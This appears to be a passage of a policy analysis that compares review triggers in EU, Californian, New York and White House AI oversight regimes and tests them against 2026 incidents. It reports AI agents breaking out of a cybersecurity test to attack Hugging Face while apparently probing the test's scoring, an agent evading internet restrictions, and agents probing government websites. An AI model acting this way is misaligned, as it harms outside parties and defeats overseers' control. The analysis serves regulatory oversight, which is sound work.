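The EU's Code of Practice covers a model's whole life, including development, which goes further than the Commission's reading of the Act. The code is voluntary, and following it is one way for a company to show that it complies with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed it, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign any of it.

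That chapter, which appears in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, contains several triggers for reviewing either a model's risk assessment or the company's framework, which sets out how the company manages risk.

| Event | What the company has to do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| The model reaches a planned point, such as a set amount of training | Run lighter tests | Set by the company in its framework |
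| A serious incident or near miss undermines the case that the model, or a similar one, is safe enough | Repeat the full risk assessment and update its report to the AI Office | A "reasonable" time |
| The model's abilities, tools or uses change materially | The same | Before release, if the company made the change deliberately |
| Someone shows that the earlier tests were unsound | The same | A "reasonable" time |
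| Six months pass, for the company's most capable models | Update the report, with some exceptions | Every six months |
| The company has reason to doubt its framework, or whether it is following it | Assess the framework | None fixed, but at least once every 12 months |

The company must send an updated report or framework to the AI Office within five business days of confirming the update. A company that takes four months to finish reassessing a model can therefore still send the result on time.

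The Code is better on what counts as a warning. It includes near misses and incidents involving similar models, so an attack by OpenAI's agents can be a reason for Anthropic or Google to reassess their own. Each company also has to state in advance the conditions under which its case for releasing a model would no longer hold, and repeat the assessment if one of them is met. These conditions could work as a proper threshold if the company writes them precisely enough for the AI Office to check.

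If the company decides that the risks are not acceptable, it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess it again. The company imposes these measures on itself, using its own definition of acceptable. After reporting a serious incident, it must update the AI Office every four weeks until the incident is resolved and send a final report within 60 days of the resolution. No deadline obliges the AI Office to act on this information.

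### American state laws

Under California's SB 53, the state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to report a critical safety incident, makes certain false statements or does not follow its own published safety framework. The law sets no penalty for the incident itself. It does not require the Office of Emergency Services to do more than review the developer's report, and gives the office no power to stop a model.

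If a company has promised in its framework to halt development at a certain level of danger, continuing past that level violates state law. The company can change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version with its reasons. A $1 million fine is small for a large developer. The EU's maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €20 billion would be €600 million.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar to California's law. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and an office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers. Under both laws, a company that reports an incident promptly and honestly is not fined for the incident.

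This arrangement is good for encouraging reports, for the same reason it works for pilots and air traffic controllers. However, a state that only collects reports could receive an alarming one and file it without acting on it.

Audits could reveal problems that never become incidents. Illinois's SB 315 introduces them from 2028, and California's SB 813 and AB 1405, both from 2026, also concern outside checks on AI. Whether an audit can trigger a review depends on who has to act on a bad result. A fine for skipping the audit isn't enough, because a company could pay for an audit every year and ignore the findings. The rule would have to send serious findings to a public body and set a deadline for that body to respond.

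### The White House accord and the channel to China

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on what Trump calls "super intelligence". AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes commitments to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. If an auditor finds something worrying, the reported terms do not oblige any federal agency to follow it up.

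The obvious agency to start a review of an AI developer is the Commerce Department's testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found in November that the centre had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research and had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Some people think being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and attention. It could also make unwelcome findings easier to suppress, especially if the centre no longer publishes.

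The White House says Trump has formally set up a Super Intelligence Force and asked his science advisers for a report on the risks. Either could lead to a review system, but neither is one yet.

At their summit in September, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for the United States and China to talk about AI incidents, along with a wider dialogue (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The next exchange was due by November. The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, such as one country mistaking a runaway agent for a deliberate attack by the other, but it doesn't give either government a right to inspect a developer. If an agent trained in California broke into a Shanghai hospital's computers, the Chinese government could ask the US government for an explanation, but the US government would still need some legal means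 of getting one from the company.

France proposed a broader effort through the G7, with a group to test advanced models and share information about incidents, but the United States declined to join the other six members in a statement, according to UA.News' *US rejects France’s G7 advanced AI safety initiative* (2026). A White House official called the plan vague and worried about needless bureaucracy. France intends to try again in December.

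### The Hugging Face attack as a test

From 11 to 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be confined to a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face. METR examined the agents' records in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board nobody had authorised, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked.

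The table separates what AI rules required from what people chose to do.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Did an AI rule require it? |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in | No |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI traced the attack to its agents, informed the European Commission and went public | The Code required a report to the AI Office. Going public was OpenAI's choice |
| By 18 August | OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold | No outside rule specified a pause |
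| Late August | The AI Office sent its first requests to leading developers | No, it used its discretion |
| 26 August | OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, published reports | No |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarted the large run | No outside approval required |
| September | Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI | No |
| 6 November | The AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their incidents in detail | No, it used its discretion |

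Hugging Face, the victim, announced the attack four days before OpenAI identified its own agents as the attackers. By then, the attack had been over for a week.

According to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, an official said on 31 July that both companies had informed the Commission before their incidents became public. OpenAI therefore did so by 21 July, a day after it made the connection and well within the Code's five-day limit for reporting a cybersecurity breach. Anthropic published six days after finding its breaches, so it may have informed the Commission either before or after the five-day limit.

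The Commission sent its incident-specific questions on 6 November, 108 days after OpenAI's disclosure. It had no enforcement powers for the first 12 of those days. During the rest, it talked to the companies, received documents they volunteered, judged these insufficient and sent its general requests in August. Still, the rule proposed earlier for serious single incidents would have started a review on the day of disclosure, with a request for records within five working days.

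OpenAI allowed a serious outside investigation, and METR's findings are more detailed than anything a regulator has published about the case. But OpenAI could have refused. A company with more to hide, or less interest in its reputation among safety researchers, might have published only a short statement.

The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, confirmed in September that it was looking into OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) that this inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed the attack, so the disclosure did not prompt it. Virkkunen says that several American states are also investigating.

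### Pauses that companies chose

In August, OpenAI paused the reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) that it uses to prepare models for release. The company itself set the conditions for restarting and judged that it had met them.

The next pause was wider. On 20 September an agent in training got around OpenAI's internet restrictions and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, and by 25 September it had paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). AP instead linked the pause to the discovery that agents had probed American government websites during the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in its extra safeguards. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra,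 which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

The September incident happened less than four weeks after the August restart. This doesn't prove that OpenAI restarted too early, since the agent may have found a weakness that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. An outside reviewer with access to the August requirements could have checked whether they covered this kind of escape, but outsiders don't have that access.

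Anthropic's pauses were narrower. It said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Halting the evaluations is a good example of a provisional hold, because Anthropic acted on a suspicion raised by a competitor's incident, before it had confirmed any breach. The Code lists incidents involving similar models as a reason to reassess, but it does not say that testing must stop in the meantime.

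At both companies, an incident or test result led to an expensive interruption. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that their leaders cited these voluntary pauses on 30 November when they asked for stricter rules. The pauses are evidence that some developers will stop when they are worried, at least for weeks. They are weaker evidence of what a company would do if it were short of money or a rival were about to overtake it, which is when a rule matters most.

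### Which parts are missing

The table rates the main regimes on the five parts of a review trigger.

| Part | EU AI Act | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 (New York is similar) | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Indicator** | Good: reports, alerts, complaints and evaluations | Good: incidents, near misses and test results | Limited: serious incidents | Weak: whatever the controls and audits find |
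| **Threshold** | Vague: "reason to suspect" | Vague: "reasonable grounds", plus fixed dates | Fairly clear, but high | Missing |
| **Duty to investigate** | Missing: the Commission may act | Present, but it falls on the company | Weak: the state must review the report | Missing |
| **Reviewing body** | Good: independent, with legal powers | Weak: the company reviews itself | Weak: no power to test or stop a model | Weak: an auditor with no legal powers |
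| **Ending** | Strong measures available, but no deadline to choose one | The company decides, and reports to the AI Office | Missing | Missing |

The Act and the Code would complement each other well, because the Act gives a reviewer strong powers but no duty to use them, while the Code requires a review but lets the company conduct it. The Commission could combine them without a new law by announcing that it will send an information request within, say, ten working days of any report of a serious cybersecurity breach, and will publish its reasons whenever it does not. It would remain free to decide what to do next. The policy would not bind the Commission as a regulation would, and a busy office might drop it after a year, but companies and the public could at least tell if it did.

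The American gaps are harder to close this way. Even if California's emergency office promised to read every report within a week, it would still have no right to see the developer's logs. The state would need to give that power to the office or to somebody else.
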